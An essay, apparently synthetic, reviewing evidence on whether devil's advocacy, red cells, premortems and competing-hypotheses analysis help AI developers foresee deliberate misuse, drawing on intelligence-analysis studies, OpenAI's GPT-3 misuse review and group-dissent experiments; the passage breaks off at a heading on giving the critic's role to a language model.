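# Do structured adversarial-imagination methods improve foresight about AI misuse?

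## What are these methods, and what would count as better foresight?

A structured technique is a fixed procedure for thinking through a question, used in place of unaided judgement or open discussion. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and businesses use such techniques to catch mistakes that ordinary discussion misses. Some techniques have people take a role they would not adopt on their own, as a critic (devil's advocacy), an enemy (red cells) or someone looking back on a failure (premortems). Handbooks usually cover analysis of competing hypotheses alongside these.

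Methods that improve foresight about misuse would help AI developers, who must decide, before releasing a system, which misuses to guard against. Misuse here means the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, which excludes accidents and models that act against their users' wishes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an approach in which the developer justifies a deployment with a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. Part of that evidence can come from proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for a harmful activity. Poor performance on them suggests that the model could not help much with the real activity. But if nobody has thought of a particular misuse, developers will not test for it or build a safeguard against it, and the safety case will look complete despite the omission.

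Researchers already recognize this gap. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist for developers, with one question about unintended uses and another about risks beyond those that come to mind first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) concedes that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible pathway to misuse, especially since a capable assistant could help bad actors find creative strategies.

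Anticipating harms falls largely to insiders, the people who build the system or have a stake in its release. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) describes a movement to address harms at the design stage, which makes researchers and developers responsible for imagining what their technology will do. The phrase "failure of imagination" comes from the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for a picture of the future too limited to capture what was coming.

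Insiders know better than anyone what the system can do, but that tells them little about the people who would abuse it. Intelligence analysts have long worried about a similar problem, which they call mirror imaging. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Artner, Girven and Bruce describe it as assuming that foreign leaders would behave as one's own leaders would. Mateski (2009), in *Red teaming*, reproduces a well-known example. India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised US agencies, and David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the failure, concluded that officials had expected India's new governing party to "behave as we behave". Mateski also quotes the analyst Gregory Treverton, who holds that we have to ask what the adversary might do given its own goals, culture and organisation, not only what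 we would do in its place. An engineer who asks "what would I do with this model if I meant harm?" will probably picture a malicious engineer. Yet real-world attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*.

### The four methods

A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against its preferred view, whatever that person believes. Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century to vet candidates for sainthood. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how US intelligence officials, after failing to foresee that war, tried to adopt the practice to keep consensus from suppressing minority views.

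A red cell is a semi-independent group that challenges an organisation's assumptions or reasons as its adversary would. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, created the agency's Red Cell the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to *Impact of Intelligence Integration on CIA Analysis* (Clement, 2021). The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as wanting it to "tell me things that others don't".

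In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. Klein (2007) presented the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* as a way to make it safe for team members to voice doubts during planning, when many would otherwise keep quiet.

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst uses a table to compare the evidence with several hypotheses and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer (1999) offered ACH in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* as a remedy for the habit of settling early on a likely answer and then looking for support. The book draws largely on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

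The four methods serve different purposes. Artner and colleagues sort structured techniques into diagnostic ones, which make assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian ones, which challenge current thinking, and imaginative ones, which encourage new perspectives and scenarios. The US Army's *RT Handbook* lists ACH as diagnostic, devil's advocacy as contrarian, and "red team analysis", the technique closest to red cell work, as imaginative. It lists the premortem separately, outside these groups.

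Premortems and red cells mainly generate possibilities. A team that asks why its release ended in scandal, or how a fraudster would use its product, produces misuse scenarios: short accounts of who might misuse a system, for what aim, by what general means and with what result. ACH is a way to weigh possibilities that somebody has already listed. People are "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities", Heuer writes, and an analyst who never lists the correct hypothesis cannot arrive at it. His procedure begins with a group brainstorm, but the table used to compare the resulting hypotheses adds no new ones. Devil's advocacy needs a view to attack, such as "this model gives a scammer no more help than a search engine does". The advocate may happen to find a new misuse, but the assignment is only to find where the claim is weak.

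The term "red cell" covers two activities, and success at one is weak evidence that the other works. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves the term for a team that adopts the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or other key player. It uses "red team" for a group that challenges an organisation's own plans and assumptions. The CIA's Red Cell, as Clement describes it, challenges assumptions and imagines unusual scenarios, which is closer to what the Ministry calls a red team.

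### Imagining misuse and probing a model

AI developers already do a great deal of red-teaming, but this does not replace imagining misuse. Red-teamers probe a finished or nearly finished model to bring out harmful behaviour. Imagining misuse means working out who would want to misuse a system and why, which does not require a model.

In 2009, Mateski made a similar distinction between "passive" red teaming, which aims to understand an opponent and anticipate its moves, and "active" red teaming, which aims to test defences and train people. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies still do the testing but have lost much of the anticipation. They say red teaming began as a way to challenge assumptions before an organisation approved a project, and that testing something already built misses that purpose. They want developers to hold premortems before starting work on a model.

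*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared the stages of work described in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in cybersecurity. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the paper recommends that a team estimate what a system's assets are worth and how likely someone is to exploit them. It also finds that AI red-teaming does too little to imitate adversaries realistically. Cybersecurity teams rely for this on threat modelling, a systematic listing of who might attack or misuse a system, how, and with what effect. The comparison covers only published papers, and companies may well do threat modelling without publishing it. Still, one practitioner in the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) described a similar gap. The team received a list of keywords and limited its discussions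 to them, which left the imagining to whoever wrote the list.

Probing and misuse scenarios cannot replace each other. Probing can establish that a model will help with a given harmful request, but not that anyone would want to make it. A misuse scenario can describe what someone might want to do, but the model may turn out to be useless for that purpose.

### Four parts of foresight

"Better foresight" can mean several things, and a method may improve one of them while leaving the rest alone or making them worse.

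Evaluators score a method's list of threats against a reference set, which is a list of threats drawn from experts or from later events. Coverage is the share of the reference set that appears on the method's list. Precision is the share of the method's list that turns out to be valid. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a team gives each of fifty scenarios a 20% chance, about ten should happen.

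Another measure is whether anyone acts on the result. In *Red Team*, Zenko describes a US Federal Aviation Administration team that covertly tested airport security before the attacks of 2001 and warned of weaknesses that terrorists could easily exploit. The agency's leadership ignored the findings, so the warnings did not affect its decisions, even though the team had succeeded by any count of threats found.

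Each method's purpose suggests which measure it should improve. A technique for generating possibilities should improve coverage. A technique for weighing possibilities can improve precision or calibration, but it cannot increase coverage beyond the list it starts with. Challenging a confident view might improve calibration without adding any possibilities to the list.

Organisations that use the techniques have seldom measured any of this. Artner and colleagues found that US intelligence agencies regularly grade samples of their finished reports for quality, but that this grading does not assess accuracy. In their own small pilot study, reports that used structured techniques generally addressed a broader range of outcomes than other reports. That is encouraging, but to show that these reports also had better coverage, someone would have to check the extra outcomes against what later happened.

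### An invented example

Suppose people misuse a system in 20 distinct ways in the two years after its release. Before the release, one group of staff used method A to imagine misuse scenarios, and another group used method B. Each scenario that matches one of the 20 misuses matches a different one.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios listed | 12 | 40 |
| Scenarios that match a later misuse | 6 | 12 |
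| Coverage | 6 of 20 = 30% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Precision | 6 of 12 = 50% | 12 of 40 = 30% |
| Misuses missed | 14 | 8 |
| Scenarios that came to nothing | 6 | 28 |

Method B catches six more misuses than method A but also produces 22 more false leads. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the list is used. Suppose checking a scenario takes effort *c* and catching a real misuse in advance is worth *v*, measured in the same units. Method A then yields 6*v* − 12*c* and method B yields 12*v* − 40*c*. B is better when 6*v* > 28*c*, or when catching a misuse is worth more than about 4.7 times the effort of checking a scenario. Early in development, when checking may take an hour's conversation and a missed misuse could do serious harm, B is clearly better. A is better when every entry on the list triggers a burdensome response, such as a new safeguard that also blocks legitimate users, or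 when reviewers have time for a dozen items and would skim forty.

The calculation counts all misuses equally, though some are worse than others. If one of the 20 does more damage than the other 19 together, the method that finds it is better, whatever the percentages. The calculation also treats A and B as alternatives. If only two of A's six hits are also among B's twelve, the two lists together cover 16 of the 20, and a developer with the resources for both methods should use both.

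Calibration is separate from both coverage and precision. If the first group had given each of its 12 scenarios a 50% chance, it would have expected six to come true, and six did. It would have been perfectly calibrated on its own list despite missing 14 of the 20 misuses. If it had given each scenario a 90% chance, it would have expected about eleven to come true and been overconfident, with the same coverage and precision.

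A method's score also depends heavily on what counts as a match. A scenario such as "someone will use this for fraud" matches almost any fraud, so a method can score well by producing vague scenarios, which are little help to people designing safeguards.

### Why misuse is hard to score

The example provides a list of the 20 misuses, but a real developer never has such a list, and the difficulty of forecasting is only part of the reason.

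People who misuse AI respond to what defenders do. According to the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, groups behind transnational threats can adapt faster than those who try to monitor and contain them. If a developer foresees one route to a harm and closes it, the same people may switch to another. A forecast that was right when the team made it would then look wrong, because the scenario it described never happened and nobody predicted the misuse that did occur.

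Preventing correctly forecast misuses also makes the forecast look worse. Suppose the developer acts on method A's list, and the new safeguards stop four of the six kinds of misuse on it that would otherwise have occurred. Then 16 kinds of misuse occur, and the list contains two of them. Measured coverage drops from 30% to 12.5%, and precision from 50% to about 17%.

Some misuse never comes to light. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes that the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems went wrong, relies on public reporting. A reference set built from such a source contains only what somebody noticed and chose to report, so it will favor methods that produce newsworthy scenarios over those that find quiet, long-running abuse. Heuer observes that analysts should not expect to find evidence of skillful deception easily,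 and that a lack of evidence leaves the hypothesis of deception unproven but does not disprove it. The same is often true of a misuse scenario that matches no reported case, so measured precision is better read as a minimum.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking experts to compile the reference set instead of waiting for events. That gives every method the same fixed target, but the score then depends on what the experts thought of. A method that turned up a real threat they had overlooked would lose precision, even though these methods are meant to find overlooked threats. Even a reliable score for one team would not show whether the technique had helped. Artner and colleagues observe that analysts who used such techniques in intelligence reports might have reached the same conclusions without them. A fair test therefore also needs people who tackle the same question unaided.

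## Which misuses have well-meaning AI developers failed to foresee?

Developers can miss a misuse by never imagining it, by imagining it but ranking it too low, or by agreeing that it matters and doing nothing. A technique that adds scenarios to a list could help in the first case, but it does little in the other two.

### A company that had never considered the question

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited it to speak about how people could misuse such software. Its scientists later wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and even when working on Ebola and neurotoxins, they had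 not considered what someone else might do with their tools.

To prepare for the talk, the scientists tested a harmful use of their own software. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. Nobody made any of them. The scientists called the result a wake-up call for their field and attributed the oversight partly to education, writing, "We are not trained to consider it."

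The scientists considered misuse after outsiders asked them a plain question, without a premortem or a devil's advocate. They already knew enough about their software to answer, but nobody had given them a reason to think about who else might want it. Asking developers directly how people could misuse their product is therefore a simpler alternative to structured techniques. If a trial compared a technique with no prompt at all, its estimate of the technique's benefit would include whatever the question achieves by itself.

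Von Csefalvay (2022), who works in the field, replied in *A different shade of grey* that the scientists had discovered nothing new, arguing that almost anyone who designs drugs by computer knows the same tools can be used for harm. This is consistent with the scientists' account, because they knew how the tools could be misused but had never pictured a person with a reason to misuse them.

Von Csefalvay also thought the danger was overstated, because a computer's prediction covers only a small part of what makes a weapon practical, and anyone set on using chemical weapons already has effective ones to choose from. On this view, the publicity would most likely lead to regulation that slowed research and protected nobody. If so, the conference invitation led the company to a scenario that was new to it but was a false lead, which would count against precision. But neither side had data on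 what would-be attackers had tried. The two sides disagree about what a weapon-maker would want, and experience of designing medicines helps little with that question.

### What OpenAI expected and what it found

OpenAI's staff had been studying the malicious use of AI since 2018, paying particular attention to influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway opinion by deception. In June 2020 the company began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a model that generates text. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews what people then did with it.

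By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for purposes that went well beyond disinformation. Staff had not anticipated some of these purposes, and had anticipated others that they "didn't expect to be so prevalent". The review's two examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had originally designed its usage rules and abuse-detection systems around risks that its own and outside research had predicted, such as misleading political content, or malware written with its programming model Codex. It adapted the rules and systems as other cases turned up.

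OpenAI foresaw that GPT-3 could be used in influence operations, but it may have focused on the wrong kind of text. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier operations, and OpenAI thought a model that wrote them automatically would be dangerous, so it capped the length of GPT-3's output. When it later ran a pilot study of longer texts, it found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. Staff came to believe that short posts, which amplify misleading content or draw people to it, could be the greater risk. The original forecast would still count as correct if it were scored only by category of misuse.

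The review has limits as evidence. OpenAI gives no counts by type of misuse, so readers cannot tell how common medical spam was compared with political content. OpenAI could also report only the misuse it detected, and bulk advertising is repetitive and probably easier to spot than a careful propaganda campaign. The defences against propaganda may also have driven some propagandists away. The company's claim that it anticipated certain misuses but underestimated them is a recollection by people with some interest in appearing to have foreseen them. Even so, the admission is more credible because companies rarely volunteer that their safeguards focused on the wrong misuses.

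### Forecasts and the recorded harms

Miles Brundage, the first author of OpenAI's review, had also led the 2018 work it refers to, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). That report drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. Its scenarios include 19 kinds of misuse. Eight concern digital security, mainly hacking and tailored deception. Five involve physical attacks with drones and other robots, and six are political, including state surveillance, fabricated videos and personalised disinformation. Brundage and colleagues warned that the list was not exhaustive and that they had not foreseen every misuse people would invent.

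The authors correctly expected convincing impersonation and fake videos of politicians, but neither medical spam nor racist role-play is among the 19. They had defined malicious use as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Even an imaginative person looking for threats to security is unlikely to think of racist role-play.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared expected risks with actual incidents on a much larger scale. It drew developers' views from 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It took researchers' views from the MIT Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. The incidents were 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, up to January 2025. The paper sorted all three sources into the same seven categories,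 and the table gives the share of each source that falls into each of five of them.

| | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

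Researchers came fairly close on malicious use, but developers did not. The table leaves out two categories, discrimination or toxic content and technical failure, which make up about 81% of what developers wrote and 51% of the incidents.

Because these shares add up to 100%, a developer who writes at length about bias will seem to neglect everything else. Dropping bias and technical failure from both lists helps correct for this. Malicious use then makes up roughly a fifth of the developers' remaining mentions but about 45% of the remaining incidents, so the gap is smaller but remains. People also copy model cards from one another, so a few popular texts could dominate the count, but when Rao and colleagues removed the duplicates, malicious use still made up only 4%.

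Other problems are harder to fix. A model card is meant to tell users what may go wrong when they use a model, so its author may see no reason to discuss criminals. Most cards had no risk section, and about 85% of the risk sections that did exist contained nothing substantive. The incidents come from press reports, which favour striking cases. Rao and colleagues also used a language model to do the sorting. Its labels for the researchers' risks matched human labels 83% of the time, and malicious use was among the categories with the most disagreement.

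Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of all incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. Disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence account for another 7%. These two groups make up nearly all of the 22% of incidents that involve malicious use, so few incidents involve the robot attacks and automated hacking that make up much of the 2018 list.

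Brundage and colleagues may still have been right about hacking. They pointed out that investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so many such attacks would never reach a database of AI incidents. The data also stop in January 2025, and a threat that was rare by then may have been slow to arrive. The comparison better supports a narrower conclusion about fraud. Their 2018 report described tailored messages that trick people out of money or information, but its scenarios gave ordinary fraud no heading of its own, and fraud became the largest group of recorded misuses.

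### What researchers write when someone asks about harm

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, positive and negative. They wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses" of their work as well as its benefits. The requirement was similar to the Swiss invitation but applied to many more researchers, and its instructions asked about impact in general without singling out misuse.

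*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of the papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable". The word "malicious" occurs only 113 times, so fewer than 6% of the papers used it, while "privacy" occurs 403 times. More papers may have described misuse in other words.

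Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Of these, 24% discussed bias, 19% privacy and 6% effects on the media, chiefly misinformation. Misuse by malicious actors came up often enough for them to treat it as a theme, but they did not count how many statements mentioned it.

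Their examples suggest that some authors mentioned misuse without thinking hard about it. One team wrote that any method of its type could have military applications and added, "Our work is no exception." Another argued that its method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was already available. That could be true of nearly every individual paper even though the papers together make misuse much easier.

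A few authors put in far more effort. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and discussed potential misuse in detail. OpenAI had credited specific people with analysing threats. Misuse of the model still surprised the company later, so a lack of effort or interest cannot fully explain why developers fail to foresee misuse.

### What they say when the question is about misuse

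For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology in 2022 and asked them directly to name harmful uses for each task they worked on. Respondents named many, frequently manipulation, oppression and surveillance, and other concerns included crimes such as fraud. The contrast with the NeurIPS statements suggests that many researchers can think of misuses when asked, though the two groups differ too much to prove it.

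Researchers who imagined misuse did not necessarily act to prevent it. Of the respondents, 77% called misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent it, 31.8% answered that they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that they considered hard to abuse, but did not explain how they could tell. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the survey, and they probably cared about misuse more than most, so the share of researchers in general who take no steps may well be higher.

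For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of them mainly in AI. They asked about unintended consequences of every kind and did not report how many interviewees brought up misuse. All 20 said researchers should consider such consequences, and 18 had already seen their own work produce some. But none looked for them proactively, and four said they spent no time on it.

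Several interviewees assumed that somebody else was checking for misuse. Students trusted their advisers to spot problems. Some professors thought students were well prepared because they now take ethics courses. Others relied on their university's ethics board, which reviews risks to study participants. US rules bar these boards from considering a project's wider effects on society, so a misuse could get past students, professors and the board without anyone making a decision about it.

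### Sorting the misses

The clearest case of a misuse that insiders never imagined is the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, where the evidence is the scientists' own testimony. Some of the cases OpenAI found were also unforeseen, although the company does not say which. Failures of this kind are the hardest to study because people seldom write down what did not occur to them. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals scientists would have had nothing to report if the invitation had gone to another company.

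OpenAI's review is the best evidence of misuses that developers imagined but ranked too low, because in it OpenAI explicitly states that some were more prevalent than expected. Fraud fits the same pattern, since forecasters had described the means of committing it by 2018, but developers devoted very little space to malicious use of any kind in their documents up to 2024.

The evidence of misuses that people imagined but did not act on comes from Kaffee and colleagues' survey and, less directly, from Do and colleagues' interviews. OpenAI also admits that it took longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. In such cases, staff can recognize the problem and still not know whether they are allowed to stop it.

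In this record, developers' failures to rank misuses well or act on them are at least as well documented as their failures to imagine them. That is a problem for methods meant mainly to widen the imagination. Premortems and red cells could add missing misuses to a list, but a team that already lists fraud needs a better estimate of how much to expect. A team that expects fraud and does nothing needs someone with the authority and time to respond, which none of the four methods provides.

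It is often impossible to tell why a developer didn't mention a particular misuse. If a model card leaves out fraud, the developer may not have thought of it, may have thought it unlikely, or may have preferred not to mention it. To tell these apart, researchers would need a private record, made before release, of which misuses the developer considered and how likely it thought each one was.

### Why well-meaning people miss misuse

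Good intentions are one explanation, and some of Do and colleagues' interviewees offered it themselves, though not as a criticism. One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful". Another, whose research aimed to reduce a social problem, saw little sense in worrying about its negative consequences. The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar argument in 1936: people who feel bound by their values to act may not consider the action's other consequences. But good intentions alone don't prevent people from foreseeing misuse. Brundage and his co-authors also meant well, and they described many misuses in a long report. They had set out to look for misuses and had invited specialists in security and counterterrorism to help.

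Expertise may explain this. Developers know how models fail, so they write about that. At NeurIPS, researchers opted out of the impact statement in 25% of theory papers but only 2% of applications papers, where they work closer to the people a system affects. Forecasters have the same limitation. The 2018 workshop brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and its scenarios lean heavily towards drones, hacking and terrorism. The list might have looked different if the organisers had also invited people who investigate consumer fraud. The scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had the technical knowledge they needed, but they lacked contact with people who think about weapons.

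Working with similar colleagues could make this worse, since people with the same training are likely to overlook the same things. Many of the computer scientists that Do and colleagues interviewed believed that more varied collaborators would help, and one blamed a uniform team for a product that users found "deeply offensive". Two-thirds of the NeurIPS papers had an author at a North American institution, and only three had one in Africa. However, none of these studies compared mixed teams with uniform ones to see which foresaw more misuse. It is also unclear which differences would matter, since a team with varied nationalities and backgrounds could still include nobody who has dealt with a fraudster.

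There is little evidence for commercial incentives, the explanation outsiders may find most natural. At NeurIPS, authors opted out of writing a statement for 7% of papers written entirely by industry researchers, compared with 11% of purely academic papers. The industry figure rests on only eight papers, and a statement may not be candid, so this does little to clear companies. But university researchers, who had no product to sell, described similar pressures. They wanted to publish quickly, and thinking about consequences slowed them down. One had worked on a project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". An incentive like that better explains why someone would go ahead despite foreseeing a misuse than why they would fail to foresee it.

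The evidence therefore lets us distinguish seeing a problem from acting on it, at least where researchers asked about both. It also suggests that the phrasing of the question matters a good deal. But it doesn't distinguish between the four explanations, because in practice they occur together. All four apply to a team of engineers with similar training who believe in their product and want to release it. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to give comparable groups the same system and compare the misuses each group lists, varying one factor at a time, such as the group's members, their incentives or the question they are asked.

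## Does an assigned devil's advocate make a group see more?

A team that agrees about the risks of its product has little reason to keep looking for others. Devil's advocacy can give it one. Suppose a team is about to release a chatbot and believes the worst misuse will be political propaganda. Its leader asks one member to argue against that belief. The advocate looks for shaky assumptions and missing evidence and presents the objections to the team, which has to defend its view, change it or give it up.

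Dialectical inquiry, a related method, requires the critic to offer a rival position as well as criticism, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The critic might argue that most misuse will be consumer fraud and that the team should spend its safeguards budget on preventing it. The group then hears at least one alternative, which devil's advocacy does not guarantee.

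The case for both methods starts from the pressure an otherwise unanimous group puts on anyone who disagrees. Nemeth told Schlitz, for *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that the final verdict matches the majority on a jury's first ballot almost 90% of the time. (The figure would also be high if most juries start out with the right answer.) Assigning someone to object should make speaking up easier, because colleagues can hardly resent a person for doing what the leader asked. Once someone raises objections, the group also has to re-examine its reasons.

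*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research in which assigned devil's advocates who kept objecting ended up disliked or isolated, even though objecting was their job. Advocates also have little to gain from pressing a point they may not believe, and according to Business Standard's *Book Extract*, they often fail to challenge the consensus vigorously.

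### An advocate compared with no critic

In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. This is good evidence that hearing the other side helps a person reconsider. It is weaker evidence for the social half of the theory, because someone weighing a critique alone does not risk offending colleagues.

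*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed the 52 studies that followed the first well-known paper on dialectical inquiry, from 1969. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The case and field studies have the advantage of using working managers, where most of the experiments used students, but case studies usually have no comparison group. Fjermestad also points out that leaders were clearly involved in the organisations' exercises and absent from the experiments, so the organisations' successes may be partly due to leaders who wanted the exercise to work.

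*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups working on a complex planning task with no clear structure. The task is closer to misuse foresight than most. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer to produce a plan. The experiment compared the methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either is better than an ordinary meeting.

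### An advocate compared with a sincere dissenter

Nemeth had doubted devil's advocacy for years before she tested it. In her first experiment, begun in 1998, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, ranging from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier testing that people would choose a low figure, and everyone chose a band below $150,000.

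The messages that participants read from the rest of the group were preprogrammed. In them, two of the other members agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth writes that they seemed to be "convincing themselves that they were right all along".

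Nemeth's experiment showed that an assigned devil's advocate made people's thinking more one-sided, which is the opposite of what the method is for. It could not show that the advocate made their decisions worse, because an injury award has no correct answer.

The second experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured something closer to foresight. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then listed as many solutions as possible. One member was the experimenters' accomplice, who typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Only what the others knew about the accomplice changed:

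| The accomplice's role | What the others knew of the accomplice's own view |
|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | Agrees with the objections |
| Devil's advocate | Unknown |
| Devil's advocate | Disagrees with the objections |
| Devil's advocate | Agrees with the objections |

Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates did better than the others. Even the advocate who was known to believe what they argued did worse than the sincere dissenter, though the two differed only in that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role.

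Nemeth argues that people respond differently to someone who is playing a role. They can't change a role-player's mind, so they have less reason to engage with the argument, and a role-player doesn't show the courage it takes to stand alone. The arguments were identical, so a half-hearted advocate can't explain the result. In a real meeting, the advocate might well be half-hearted too, which would widen the gap. But Nemeth's advocate was scripted and couldn't answer a colleague's reply, so a quick-witted advocate in the same room might do better.

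Lists of solutions are roughly the closest thing in this literature to lists of misuse scenarios. If the finding carries over, an assigned advocate would add little to the range of scenarios a group lists, and a sincere dissenter would add more.

### When an advocate has helped a group

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, the tendency to stick with a losing course of action or put more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and told one member of some groups to play devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that already disagreed and had an advocate.

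A like-minded team that appoints one of its own members to object is the less encouraging combination, and the more familiar one for an AI company. Less escalation is also not always wiser, because an option that has lost money so far may still be the better bet. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss how rational the reduction was.

Devil's advocates have also helped when group members knew different things. In what psychologists call a hidden profile, each member has information the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling it. Groups usually fail to do this because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions in this situation than groups that talked freely.

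These groups also had more affective conflict, which is personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. A team may therefore pick the right option but carry it out badly. Waddell and colleagues recommend the method only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, and they warn that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to uncover. De Dreu and Weingart write that disagreement in general helps decisions at first but soon stops helping as conflict intensifies.

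Real disagreement also seems to help with hidden profiles. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues ran an experiment with 135 groups of three and concluded that dissent among the members' initial preferences improved decisions. An earlier experiment with 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), compared real dissent with an assigned devil's advocate. Real dissent did more to curb groups' habit of searching mainly for information that supports their favourite option.

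Schwenk's summary and Waddell's experiment compared an assigned advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth compared one with a person who actually held the dissenting view. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because an assigned advocate can help more than having no advocate but less than a real dissenter.

The difference in tasks may explain why three kinds of advocate all failed to help Nemeth's participants think of more solutions. In a hidden profile, someone in the group already knows the missing facts, and any challenge that keeps the discussion open gives them a chance to come out. In Greitemeyer's divided groups, at least one member already disagreed with the others, and the advocate may have kept the others from winning that person over. Nemeth's participants had to come up with ideas that nobody had yet offered. An advocate may therefore be good at drawing out facts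 and doubts that a group already has but poor at prompting new ideas. None of these experiments varied the kind of task, so this is only a plausible reading.

### Writing the case against one's own decision

Nemeth makes an exception to her scepticism for a practice at Finchwood Capital, an investment firm. After researching and choosing a stock to buy, the firm's staff spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and they have to defend what they wrote when questioned. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is "like a clone of authentic dissent".

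Her praise doesn't necessarily conflict with her experiments, even though the writer of such a memo is also carrying out an assignment. The experiments measured how a critic affects an audience, while the memo is supposed to affect its author, who has to find the objections instead of reciting them and may come to believe some of them. Several days also leave time to look things up and talk to people. An engineer told to argue for ten minutes that a product will help scammers can only draw on what engineers know, but with a week, the engineer could telephone a bank's fraud department.

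The Finchwood example doesn't test whether the memos improve decisions, because Nemeth doesn't compare decisions made with and without them. The practice also takes a lot of resources, so a developer could use it for a few important assumptions, such as which group of users is most likely to cause harm, but not for every entry on a list.

### Giving the role to a language model

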